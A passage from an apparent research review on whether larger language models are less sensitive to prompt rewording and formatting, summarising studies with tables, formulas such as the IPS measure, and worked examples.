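The next table sorts 17 same-family comparisons from these studies by the change in sensitivity between the smallest and largest model. A change of up to a fifth counts as flat. The figures are standard deviations for the first two studies and spreads for the others, all in percentage points.

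| Study | Fell | Flat | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voronov and colleagues | Falcon, DBPedia: 23 → 6<br>Llama 2, DBPedia: 9 → 5<br>Llama 2, TREC: 14 → 6 | Falcon, SST-2: 17 → 17<br>Llama 2, SST-2: 17 → 14 | |
| Seleznyov and colleagues, option ranking | Llama 3: 4.5 → 3<br>Qwen2.5: 4 → 2<br>Gemma 2: 3 → 1.5 | | |
| Seleznyov and colleagues, written answers | | Llama 3: 5.5 → 5.5<br>Qwen2.5: 6 → 7<br>Gemma 2: 14 → 16 | |
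| Su and colleagues, separator not named | Llama 3.1, ARC: 5.8 → 2.6 | Llama 3.1, MMLU: 18.3 → 16.1 | Llama 3.1, CommonsenseQA: 29.1 → 40.0 |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL: 9.1 → 2.7 | GPT-5.2: 4.2 → 4.2 | Gemma-3: 3.9 → 5.9 |

Sensitivity fell in eight comparisons, stayed roughly flat in seven and rose in two. Where it fell, the larger model was 4 to 40 times the size of the smaller one, and sensitivity dropped by a third to three quarters, typically by about half. Where it rose, it rose by 38% and 49%, and the smaller model had low accuracy in both cases. By the same rule, the nine template comparisons in POSIX would add one rise, in OLMo, and eight flat results.

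Several comparisons use the same models, so they aren't independent and the totals are only a rough guide. The results differ more clearly by scoring method than by model family. Sensitivity fell with model size in seven of the eleven comparisons that used option ranking and in one of the six that used written answers. Those six are closer to everyday use, since chatbots give written answers, but three involve only models below 10 billion parameters and the other three come from one benchmark.

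## Do larger models of the same family react less to rewording?

Larger models usually answer reworded prompts better than smaller models of the same family, but their results don't reliably vary less between wordings. Studies of older models found mixed effects of size. In newer families, the variation more often falls as models grow, though most of that fall coincides with higher accuracy. Large models can still do badly on some wordings.

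### Reworded instructions in early models

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, wrote 550 prompts by hand, in parallel sets that differed in one grammatical feature or one word. For example, they rewrote "Do you find this movie review positive?" as an order, a statement, a passive sentence and a question in the past tense. They also tried different modal verbs ("Might you find...") and rarer nouns, such as "appraisal" for "review". They tested the models on six datasets without worked examples and scored them by option ranking.

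The models included OPT, a series Meta released in 2022, and its instruction-tuned version, OPT-IML, each at 1.3 and 30 billion parameters. From the smaller size to the larger, the gap between the best and worst prompts narrowed on only one dataset. It stayed about the same on three and widened on two, in one case from 5 points to 12.

The next table shows how much accuracy differs between the best and worst of seven modal verbs in the prompt on two film-review classification tests, calculated from the averages that Leidinger and colleagues list.

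| Test | OPT, 1.3B → 30B | OPT-IML, 1.3B → 30B |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 8.9 → 16.9 points | 0.8 → 0.6 points |
| IMDB | 10.0 → 6.1 points | 1.7 → 3.9 points |

Size had no consistent effect, while instruction tuning reduced the difference in all four comparisons between models of equal size. But the tuning data for OPT-IML included both of these tests, so tuning may help less on unfamiliar tasks. The modal verbs are also an imperfect test of rewording, because few users would ask "Must you find this movie review positive?"

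On ARC-Easy, both 1.3B models averaged between 27% and 34%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The tuned 30B model averaged 64% to 71%, so a gap of the same size is a better result for it than for the small models.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to produce about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions, removed the faulty ones by hand, and collected 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks. They focused mainly on how the ranking of models changes between paraphrases, and they don't report a trend with model size.

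However, they tested five sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and list the average effect of common small edits on each. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction lowered the accuracy of the 780-million-parameter version by 28 points and raised that of the 3-billion version by 46. The accuracy of the 11-billion version changed by only 1 point.

Averaging the size of the change over the 17 edits that affect wording gives this pattern:

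| Flan-T5 parameters | 80 million | 250 million | 780 million | 3 billion | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in accuracy | 5 points | 3 points | 7 points | 10 points | 3 points |

The largest model was among the least sensitive to rewording, but sensitivity rose with model size before it fell. The researchers tested each instruction on only 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Some individual rewordings also changed accuracy by more than the averages suggest. Replacing "contain" with "have" in one instruction raised the 11-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 62% to 88%.

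### The worst wording of each request

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) reworded whole requests, because chatbot users don't usually write a general instruction and then apply it to hundreds of questions. They took a small set of open-ended requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected the paraphrases by hand where necessary.

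GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers with its own and estimated the probability that the model's answer was better. A score of 50% means the two were equally good. For each request, the researchers took the best and worst scores among the eleven wordings, then averaged the best scores and the worst scores separately over all requests.

| Model | Average | Worst wording | Best wording | Gap | Standard deviation |
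|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 19.5% | 5.4% | 43.5% | 38.1 | 13.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 24.0% | 4.8% | 52.1% | 47.2 | 16.3 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% | 45.5 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 15.3% | 4.4% | 36.6% | 32.2 | 11.8 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% | 53.7 | 19.1 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models follow instructions better but are no more robust to rewording. Llama 2's average score rose by almost 10 points from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion one, but its standard deviation across wordings also rose, from 13.3 to 15.6. The 70B model was slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo with its best wordings but almost always lost to it with its worst.

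The standard deviation doesn't rise steadily with size, since the 13B Llama 2 model had a higher one than the 70B. Part of the rise is also due to the better average, because the largest standard deviation possible for an average $a$ is $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$, which is highest at 50%. Llama 2's standard deviation was 34% of this maximum at 7B, 38% at 13B and 34% at 70B, so the largest model was about as sensitive as the smallest. For Gemma, the share rose from 33% to 41%, so the larger model was more sensitive even after this adjustment.

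The result here also depends on the measure, since POSIX values for paraphrases were lower for the 13B chat model than for the 7B one. As in ProSA, inconsistent judging may have added to the measured variation.

The gap of 45.5 points for Llama-2-70B isn't comparable with the spreads that FormatSpread reports, because FormatSpread looks for one format that is best for a whole test, while Cao and colleagues picked a separate best and worst wording for every request. Sadrieh shows that a gap calculated separately for each question can't be smaller than the gap for the whole test. The 70B model's per-request gap also grew with the number of wordings, from an average of 16.3 points with two to 33.6 with five.

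### Do the same wordings cause trouble at every size?

Sclar and colleagues found that a format that suits one size of Llama 2 often doesn't suit another, and Cao and colleagues found much the same for wording. All three Llama 2 models had the same worst wording for only about 2% of requests, compared with the 0.8% expected by chance.

They also used a statistic called Kendall's W to compare how the models ranked all eleven wordings. For the three Llama 2 models, it was 0.443, which they describe as moderate agreement. But with only three models, random rankings would give about 0.33. A value of 0.443 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.16 between pairs of model sizes, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

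The 70B model was slightly better than chance at recognising good prompts. When the researchers showed it the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would lead to a better response, it chose correctly 59% of the time. The two smaller models were right about half the time. But letting the models rewrite the prompts as they preferred made performance worse, and the 70B model's average score fell from 29.2% to 15.7%.

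Combining the model's predictions over all eleven wordings worked better. It gave the 70B model a score of 31.4% regardless of the user's wording, slightly above the model's usual average. The 7B model also gained, but the 13B model dropped from 24.0% to 17.3%. The method requires several times as much computation as answering once.

### How the average can rise while the worst case stays poor

A question can be one that a model answers correctly with every wording, with some wordings, or with none. The average score improves when questions move from "none" to "some", but the worst-case score improves only when questions reach "every". This invented example has 100 questions, each with ten wordings:

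| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with every wording | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Right with half the wordings | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong with every wording | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Average score | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Score with each question's worst wording | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Score with each question's best wording | 30% | 50% | 70% |

From the small model to the medium one, the average rises by 10 points and the worst case doesn't change. The gap between the best and worst cases doubles because the medium model can answer 20 more questions, but only with some wordings. The large model can answer many of the questions however they are worded, so its gap is smaller again. This could explain why sensitivity peaked in the middle of the size range for both Flan-T5 and Llama 2, although neither study tested the explanation.

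The worst case is also demanding because small chances of failure accumulate across wordings. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time with any one wording, and its failures are independent, it will get all ten wordings right on about 35% of questions. If it answers correctly 95% of the time, it will get all ten right on about 60%.

Two studies from 2026 found this combination of good averages and poor consistency in other models. *Same Question, Different Answers* tested 13 models on factual questions and maths problems. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly between paraphrases, but in the worst case a model alternated between right and wrong answers on more than 23% of questions. Models often got a question right with at least one paraphrase, which suggests they had the knowledge but didn't always retrieve it.

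*Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that cause factual errors, then tested other models on paraphrases of questions they had answered correctly in the original wording. Larger and stronger models generally made fewer errors on a single paraphrase, but they still failed some questions on the worst of several paraphrases. Because the paraphrases were written to cause errors, ordinary users would probably see these failures less often.

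### Easy questions are not a safe zone

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether capable models are sensitive to wording only on questions near the limit of their ability. They studied OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's LLaMA models and BLOOM, an open model from a scientific collaboration, and compared the results with how difficult people find the questions.

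The study described in the Universitat Politècnica de València's press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* found that scaling up and further tuning made models steadier across natural phrasings of a question, but that pockets of variability remained at different levels of difficulty. According to the press release, a prompt that works well on complex tasks can still produce wrong answers on simple ones. Someone who tests a wording on hard questions therefore can't assume it will work on easy ones.

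Newer models improved mainly on difficult tasks and still made mistakes on easy ones. They were also more likely to give a wrong answer where earlier models would have avoided answering. This makes sensitivity to wording harder for users to notice, because a bad wording leads to a plausible error rather than a refusal.

After finishing the paper, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar problems, including sensitivity to wording, in OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. They call these examples anecdotal, and such examples can't show how common these problems were. They used public chat interfaces for all the models except Llama, and answers there can differ between attempts even with the same wording.

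### Newer families on reworded questions

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) compared model sizes within three more recent families. Each multiple-choice question appeared in its original wording and in two paraphrases, one by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models answered every version with the options in eight different orders. Choi calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the three versions of each question, averaged it over all questions, and reported the result on a logarithmic scale.

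Converted back to percentage points, the average standard deviations are:

| Family and sizes | General knowledge | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B → 405B | 22.0 → 10.7 → 10.4 | 26.4 → 11.6 → 7.4 |
| Mistral, 7B → 24B | 15.8 → 11.5 | 15.1 → 9.2 |
| Qwen3, 4B → 30B | 13.9 → 11.4 | 4.5 → 6.1 |

The largest model in each family was the steadiest in five of the six comparisons. But the big improvement from Llama-3.1-8B to 70B is misleading, because Choi kept only questions on which the 8B model had been inconsistent across the three versions, which was bound to make that model look sensitive. The comparison between 70B and 405B is fairer. From 70B to 405B, the variation hardly changed on general knowledge and fell by about a third on maths.

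Higher accuracy accounts for most of the remaining improvement. Mistral's accuracy on maths, for instance, rose from 34% at 7B to 90% at 24B, which leaves much less room for variation. Mistral's standard deviation was 32% of the maximum possible at its accuracy for the 7B model, and 31% for the 24B model. Leaving out Llama-3.1-8B, this share was between 30% and 35% in ten of the twelve remaining results. The other two, both for Qwen3 on maths, were lower but rose with model size, from 19% to 25%.

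These results give little reason to think that larger models are better at recognising that two questions have the same meaning. The exception in Qwen3 may also have to do with the design of the 30B model, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token and by that count is no larger than the 4B model.

Sadrieh's experiments provide better evidence that larger models are less sensitive to rewording for reasons beyond their higher accuracy. He trained two sizes of Llama 3 (1B and 8B) and Qwen3 (0.6B and 8B) to follow instructions, then tested them on 11 unfamiliar datasets with several human-written prompts for each. To avoid giving a model credit for failing consistently, he measured variance only on questions that it answered well with at least one prompt. With the best training methods, the variance was about 0.06 in the small models and below 0.03 in the large ones. The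 larger Qwen3 model had lower variance even though its average score was only slightly higher than the smaller one's.

As the models grew, the gap between the best and worst prompts for a whole dataset fell from 0.287 to 0.217 in Llama, on a scale from 0 to 1, but rose in Qwen3. The large Qwen3 model's answers varied less than the small one's, but a bad prompt was more likely to be bad for many questions at once, which helps explain the wider gap. Prompts that helped with some questions and hurt with others accounted for 66% of the variation in the small model and 41% in the large one.

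These comparisons don't isolate size, however, because Sadrieh trained all the parameters of the small models but only a small set of added parameters in the 8B models. He also advises caution about Qwen3-8B, because its training left out the output layer, which may explain its unusual results.

### Slightly altered instructions

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 541 requests from the IFEval benchmark. Each request contains requirements, such as a length or a format, that a program can check. The researchers added nine variants of each request and counted it as solved only if the model met the requirements in all ten versions.

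Only three of the nine variants are rephrasings. Three others add an unscored requirement, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The last three change the task or its requirements, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model may fail one of these because the new task is harder, so the results for all ten versions overstate sensitivity to wording.

The researchers also report the share of requests that a model solved in the original wording and all three rephrasings, which is a much better measure of sensitivity to rewording.

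| Model | Original only | Original and three rephrasings | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models, but its score fell by 18.3% of its original value across all ten versions and by 5.7% with rephrasings alone. For the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, the falls were 61.8% and 28.6%. Rewording therefore lowered its score far more than GPT-5's, but the two models come from different developers and GPT-5's size is unknown.

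Larger models generally did better within families too. The exception was Qwen3-14B, which solved fewer of the original requests than Qwen3-32B but solved more requests in all ten versions. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of parameters to be reliable, and that adding more beyond that may not help. Qwen3-32B's reasoning could also be responsible, since giving it more room to reason before answering sometimes made it less reliable.

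Training made a large difference at a fixed size. Llama-3.3-70B solved all ten versions of 71.0% of the requests, while the older Llama-3.1-70B did so for only 57.1%. In a smaller experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions slightly lowered its reliability. Training it on varied versions of IFEval requests steadily raised its reliability, but those versions were closely related to the test.

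When a program can check the answers, repeated attempts can help more than extra parameters. Qwen3-4B overtook Llama-3.3-70B when it could write three answers to each prompt and a checker picked one that met the requirements. Llama had only one attempt per prompt, so the comparison favours the smaller model. The method is also harder to use for open questions, where no simple program can identify the right answer.

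## Does a model's internal processing become steadier with size?

Larger models usually combine the words of a question more consistently than smaller ones in the same family when the prompt's format changes, according to the broadest study of the subject so far, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (ICML 2026). Qin, Wang and colleagues tested 50 open models and concluded that sensitivity falls systematically as parameter counts rise. Other measures of internal steadiness give less regular results, and in some families the steadiest model is middle-sized.

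### Splitting a score into contributions from words

Two prompts can lead a model to the same answer for different reasons, and measures that compare only the answers don't detect this. For example, the model may rely on a particular phrase in the question with one layout and on several separate words with another.

To detect it, Qin and colleagues hide the words of a question and its answer options in every possible combination, replacing each hidden word with a filler token. For every combination, they record the model's score for the correct answer:

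$$v = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives the correct answer. The score is zero when $p$ is 50%, positive above that and negative below it.

Their illustration is the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner. Suppose a model has to identify this meaning, and hiding one or both words gives these invented scores with two prompt templates:

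| Words the model can see | Score with template A | Score with template B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither word | −3 | −3 |
| Only "green" | −2 | 0 |
| Only "hand" | −2 | −1 |
| Both words | 1 | 1 |

With template A, showing "green" alone raises the score from −3 to −2, so "green" contributes 1. "Hand" also contributes 1. If the two words acted separately, showing both would give a score of −1. The actual score is 1, so the pair contributes a further 2, as expected if the model recognised the idiom. With template B, "green" contributes 3 and "hand" contributes 2, so acting separately they would give a score of 2. The actual score is 1, so the pair contributes −1.

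The complete sentence gets a score of 1, or a probability of 73%, with both templates. A user would see no difference, even though the idiom helps the model with one template and hurts it with the other.

The same calculation works for larger groups of words. The contribution of a group $S$ is

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |S'|} \, v(x_{S'})$$

where $S'$ stands for each possible selection of words from the group, including none and all of them, $v(x_{S'})$ is the score when the model can see only those words, and the vertical bars count words. The contributions of all the groups, added to the score with every word hidden, equal the score for the whole question. The study also calculates a second kind of contribution, which takes effect when any one of several words is present, such as "terrible" or "awful" in a complaint.

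There are 1,024 ways to choose which of ten words to hide, and each extra word doubles that number. But most contributions are close to zero, and the largest 3% to 5% were enough to reproduce the models' scores with little error.

The method shows how a model's answer depends on combinations of words. This is indirect evidence about the model's internal processing, because the method uses only output probabilities and doesn't examine internal representations.

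### From contributions to a sensitivity score

Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS) is the average relative change in these contributions between two templates. The relative change is the absolute difference between a contribution's two values, divided by the average of their absolute values. In the example, "green" goes from 1 to 3, which gives 2/2 = 1. "Hand" goes from 1 to 2, which gives 1/1.5 = 0.67. The pair goes from 2 to −1, which gives 3/1.5 = 2. The average is 1.22.

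The full formula averages over questions and pairs of templates:

$$\text{IPS} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathbb{E}_{T,\hat{T}}\left[\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{S \in \Omega}\frac{|\tilde{I}_S(x|T) - \tilde{I}_S(x|\hat{T})|}{\big(|\tilde{I}_S(x|T)| + |\tilde{I}_S(x|\hat{T})|\big)/2}\right]\right]$$

$x$ is a question with its options, and $T$ and $\hat{T}$ are two templates. $\tilde{I}_S$ is the contribution after rescaling, which sets the largest contribution for each prompt to 1 and the smallest to 0, while keeping the signs. $\Omega$ is the set of main contributions, those whose rescaled size is above 0.1 with at least one of the templates. (The worked example leaves out the rescaling.)

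IPS runs from 0 to 2. Any contribution that changes sign counts as 2, and one that doubles or halves counts as 0.67. Small contributions can have a large effect on the result. For example, one that falls from 0.11 to 0.01 counts as 1.67, although it was barely large enough to include.

### The same answer can hide large changes

Qin and colleagues call a contribution unstable if it changes sign, more than doubles or falls by more than half. In their example cases, 60% to 80% of the main contributions were unstable even when the model gave the same answer with both templates. Across the whole test, most contributions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same.

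When the answer changed, about half the main contributions reversed sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% stayed stable, depending on the model. Contributions are therefore steadier when the answer stays the same, but an unchanged answer is weak evidence that a model is using the question in the same way.

### The trend across six series

The 50 models came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM families. All answered multiple-choice questions from ARC and MMLU in five templates. The templates differed in whether "Answers" was in capitals, whether one or two colons followed it, and whether the option labels had a full stop or a bracket.

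Six series had enough sizes for Qin and colleagues to study the effect of parameter count. These are their IPS values on ARC, where lower means steadier:

| Series and sizes | IPS |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, 7B → 13B → 70B | 1.716 → 1.628 → 1.507 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B → 13B → 70B | 1.691 → 1.541 → 1.433 |
| Qwen2 instruct, 0.5B → 1.5B → 7B → 72B | 1.669 → 1.477 → 1.368 → 1.304 |
| Qwen2.5 instruct, 0.5B → 1.5B → 3B → 7B → 14B → 32B → 72B | 1.684 → 1.676 → 1.606 → 1.565 → 1.454 → 1.430 → 1.268 |
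| Qwen3 instruct, 0.6B → 1.7B → 4B → 8B → 14B → 32B | 1.668 → 1.639 → 1.484 → 1.499 → 1.425 → 1.406 |
| OLMo-2 instruct, 1B → 7B → 13B → 32B | 1.739 → 1.629 → 1.631 → 1.623 |

IPS fell in 19 of the 21 steps from one size to the next, and the largest model was the steadiest in every series. Studies of answers and accuracy have found much less regular patterns. The researchers report the same trend on MMLU. Their ranking of the models hardly changed when they tried 16 different cut-offs in place of 0.1.

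The improvement from the smallest model to the largest ranged from 7% in OLMo-2 to 25% in Qwen2.5. OLMo-2 improved only between 1 and 7 billion parameters, then stayed flat up to 32 billion. Even Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the steadiest of the 50 models, scored 1.268, far from zero. If every contribution either stayed the same or changed sign, that score would mean 63% changed sign, compared with 88% for Mistral-7B-v0.3, the most sensitive model at 1.752.

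The small rise in Qwen3 between 4 and 8 billion parameters may come from how the researchers hid words. They used an end-of-text token for the 4B model and a filler token meant for images for the 8B and 14B models. Because IPS depends on how a model reacts to the hidden words, the choice of token could skew the comparison in either direction.

A clearer exception is the first generation of OLMo, which the researchers left out of their size comparison. Its IPS was 1.632 at 1 billion parameters and 1.699 at 7 billion. The larger model was also more sensitive in the POSIX experiments, which used a different measure and different prompts, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of either method.

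Models of similar size also differed greatly. Among the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, IPS ranged from 1.368 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, a gap almost as large as the improvement in Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The newer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was much less steady than its predecessor, scoring 1.565. The filler tokens also differ between families, but differences this large suggest that training matters as well as size.

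To check whether the trend holds outside multiple-choice tests, Qin and colleagues used requests from Dolly-15k, a collection of tasks such as open questions and summaries. They changed the template, paraphrased the instruction or reordered it. One paraphrase changed a request to "identify" characters who are "bald or balding" into a request to "select" figures who are "losing their hair or bald". Larger models were again steadier, but these experiments mainly used Llama 2, so they provide little evidence about other model families.

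### Tuning and worked examples

Instruction tuning lowered IPS in 14 of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models. The exception was OLMoE-7B, where IPS rose slightly from 1.711 to 1.723. Tuning sometimes lowered IPS as much as a large increase in model size did. It lowered IPS by 0.210 in Qwen2-7B, while going from 7 to 70 billion parameters lowered it by 0.209 in the Llama 2 base models. In Llama-2-7B, tuning lowered it by only 0.025.

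Qin and colleagues suggest that tuned models have learned what each part of a template does and can focus on the question. Tuned models were also steadier in their tests on the open-ended requests, whereas POSIX found the chat version of Llama-2-7B much more sensitive than the base version to paraphrases of such requests. Both results could be right, because IPS depends on the correct answer and the POSIX index does not.

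In most of the models tested, the first worked example lowered IPS more than later ones did. But the researchers tested this with only one pair of templates, the pair that had caused the most sensitivity without examples. The prompts with examples also began with an instruction, absent from the five original templates, to choose the best option and reply only with its letter. This instruction may account for some of the improvement that came with the first example.

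### Mixture-of-experts models and the meaning of size

Most of the models discussed so far are dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the number active for any one token.

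IPS tracks the number of active parameters more closely than the total. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, with about 3 billion active parameters, scored 1.580, between the dense Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters (1.639 and 1.484). The dense 32-billion-parameter model, which has a similar total, scored 1.406.

Qin and colleagues conclude that the design itself also makes models more sensitive. They compared four mixture-of-experts models with dense models that had similar numbers of active parameters:

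| Mixture-of-experts model and dense model | Active parameters | IPS on ARC | IPS on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.7B and 3B | 1.665 and 1.606 | 1.640 and 1.625 |
| OLMoE-7B and OLMo-1B | 1B and 1B | 1.714 and 1.632 | 1.717 and 1.658 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-4B | 3B and 4B | 1.642 and 1.568 | 1.680 and 1.599 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3B and 4B | 1.580 and 1.483 | 1.617 and 1.551 |

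The mixture-of-experts model had the higher IPS in all eight comparisons, but in the two Qwen3 pairs the dense model has a third more active parameters. If IPS falls smoothly between the dense 1.7B and 4B instruct models, a dense 3B model would score about 1.54 on ARC, which would remove roughly half the gap in the last row.

The OLMo result also depends on the choice of dense model. The dense OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has as many active parameters as OLMoE-7B-Instruct, scored slightly worse on ARC (1.739 against 1.723). The Mistral family doesn't fit the pattern either. Mixtral-8x7B was steadier than the dense Mistral-7B in the base versions (1.695 against 1.752), and the tuned versions tied at 1.631. The researchers attribute this to Mixtral's 13 billion active parameters, almost twice Mistral-7B's total.

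They suggest that the extra sensitivity arises because a new template may lead the router to choose different experts, so that different parts of the model process the same question. They didn't record which experts the models used. *Variational Routing* (2026) provides some indirect support. It added a very small amount of random noise inside a mixture-of-experts model, and the choice of experts changed considerably in several groups of layers. Changing colons or capitals could plausibly have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

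### Which contributions become steadier?

Qin and colleagues also compared contributions from groups of different sizes. They called a group small if it contained at most a third of the words in the question and options, and large if it contained more than two thirds. Contributions from small groups were the steadiest to begin with and gained the most steadiness as models grew. Those from medium-sized groups gained less, and those from large groups were very unstable at every model size.

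Instruction tuning, worked examples and dense designs were associated with the same pattern. The researchers describe this as a common mechanism behind all four effects and suggest that models learn stable relationships between a few words more easily than between many.

But part of the difference between small and large groups comes from how contributions are calculated. The contribution of a single word is the difference between two scores, while that of a ten-word group combines 1,024 scores. If a new template shifted every score by an independent random amount, the contribution would typically change by 1.4 times the typical shift for one word and 32 times for ten words. Real shifts are not independent, but Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also argue in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) that contributions from many variables are more sensitive to small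 amounts of noise. They tested this in small networks for images and tabular data. *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (2023) gives a proof for a simplified case.

Contributions from large groups may therefore score close to the maximum of 2 in almost any model, leaving little room for an effect of model size. The pattern also shows where the improvement occurs, but not what causes it. A more direct test would be to make contributions from small groups steadier and check whether fewer answers change.

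### Does a lower IPS mean steadier answers?

Across the 50 models, IPS correlates well with how often a model's answers stay the same, but this correlation alone doesn't show how many fewer answers would change if a model's IPS fell from, say, 1.6 to 1.4.

The rescaling could also exaggerate the benefit of model size. A weak model that learns little from the question may have only small, erratic contributions. Rescaling sets the largest of them to 1, however small it was, so random variation can look like a large change in how the model uses the question. IPS is not adjusted for accuracy, so some of its fall with model size may reflect larger models being better at the task, as with PSS.

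IPS also depends on how models respond to text with missing words, which is rare in ordinary prompts. If larger models process such text better, their IPS could fall without any change in how they process complete questions. The number of combinations also limits the method to short inputs. For the longer Dolly-15k requests, the researchers had to merge some words into phrases and leave others out. They reduced one request to 13 units, which still required 8,192 combinations.

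### Comparing internal states directly

Qin and colleagues also tried two simpler measures, based on the list of numbers that a model's last layer produces for each prompt. One of them, cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. They used it to compare base and tuned models, but their figures also allow a comparison of sizes:

| Series and sizes | Similarity between templates |
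|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, 7B → 13B → 70B | 0.770 → 0.942 → 0.911 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B → 13B → 70B | 0.781 → 0.927 → 0.795 |
| Qwen3 base, 4B → 8B → 14B | 0.914 → 0.995 → 0.947 |
| Qwen3 instruct, 4B → 8B → 14B | 0.779 → 0.962 → 0.932 |

The smallest model was the least steady in all four series, but the middle one was the steadiest. The researchers reject this kind of measure, partly because it doesn't show a consistent benefit from instruction tuning. That reason is weak because it assumes that IPS measures the effect of tuning correctly. Their better reason is that a large change in the internal numbers may not affect the answer at all, while the contributions behind IPS always add up to the model's score.

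An independent study found a similar peak in some model families. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested 16 models on 4,411 facts and maths problems. They presented each item in its original form and with changes of wording, format, context and language, then compared the model's internal states just before it answered. Before comparing, they removed any shift that affected all items equally, because such a shift doesn't make items harder to tell apart.

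Their main measure, latent state stability, is 1 if a fact's internal state doesn't move at all. It is 0.5 if the state moves as far as the typical distance between two different facts of the same type. These are the averages over facts and maths problems:

| Family and sizes | Latent state stability |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B → 7B → 14B → 32B | 0.475 → 0.516 → 0.545 → 0.480 |
| OLMo-2, 1B → 7B → 13B → 32B | 0.431 → 0.542 → 0.606 → 0.532 |
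| Gemma 3, 1B → 4B → 12B → 27B | 0.585 → 0.677 → 0.650 → 0.684 |
| Llama 3, 1B → 3B → 8B → 70B | 0.538 → 0.617 → 0.646 → 0.666 |

The smallest model was again the least stable in each family. Llama 3 became more stable at every step up in size, but Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 became less stable from 13 or 14 billion parameters to 32 billion, even though their accuracy rose. Measured by IPS, Qwen2.5 improved slightly over the same step and OLMo-2 stayed about the same. In both studies, very small models were less steady than larger ones, but the results differ on whether growth beyond about 14 billion parameters reliably helps.

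Changes in language and context go beyond prompt sensitivity in the usual sense, but they don't seem to explain the disagreement, because leaving out any one type of change hardly altered the ranking of the models. The method of reading the internal states mattered much more. Shi and colleagues translate states from different layers into a common form before comparing them, and without this step, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original.

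The measure is more dependable for comparing facts within one model. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered a question correctly in its original form, it answered altered versions correctly 83.8% of the time if its internal state was among the more stable ones, and 66.3% of the time if it was among the less stable.

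## How much do the largest commercial models still vary?

The strongest commercial models still change some of their answers when the prompt changes, but on standard tests they usually lose only a few points of accuracy. Typing errors and stray spaces generally do more harm than layout changes.

These results can't show how prompt sensitivity changes with model size, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seldom publish parameter counts. They can only show whether it persists in strong models. Earlier examples suggest that it does. Two small versions of GPT-5.2 (December 2025) varied with the format of image questions, and GPT-5 (August 2025) followed some instructions as originally worded but failed when they were rephrased.

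### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and one of GPT-4, all from June 2023, and a November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo. They wrote each prompt in plain text, in Markdown (which marks headings with hash signs), and in YAML and JSON, which programs use to store and exchange data. In every format, the prompt contained the same five parts: a role for the model, instructions, examples, a description of the output and the user's request.

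The table gives the gap between the best and worst formats, calculated from the reported scores. The translation tests measure similarity to a reference program, and the others measure correctness.

| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.7 points | 3.5 points | 7.3 points |
| HumanEval, programming | 19.6 | 54.3 | 3.7 |
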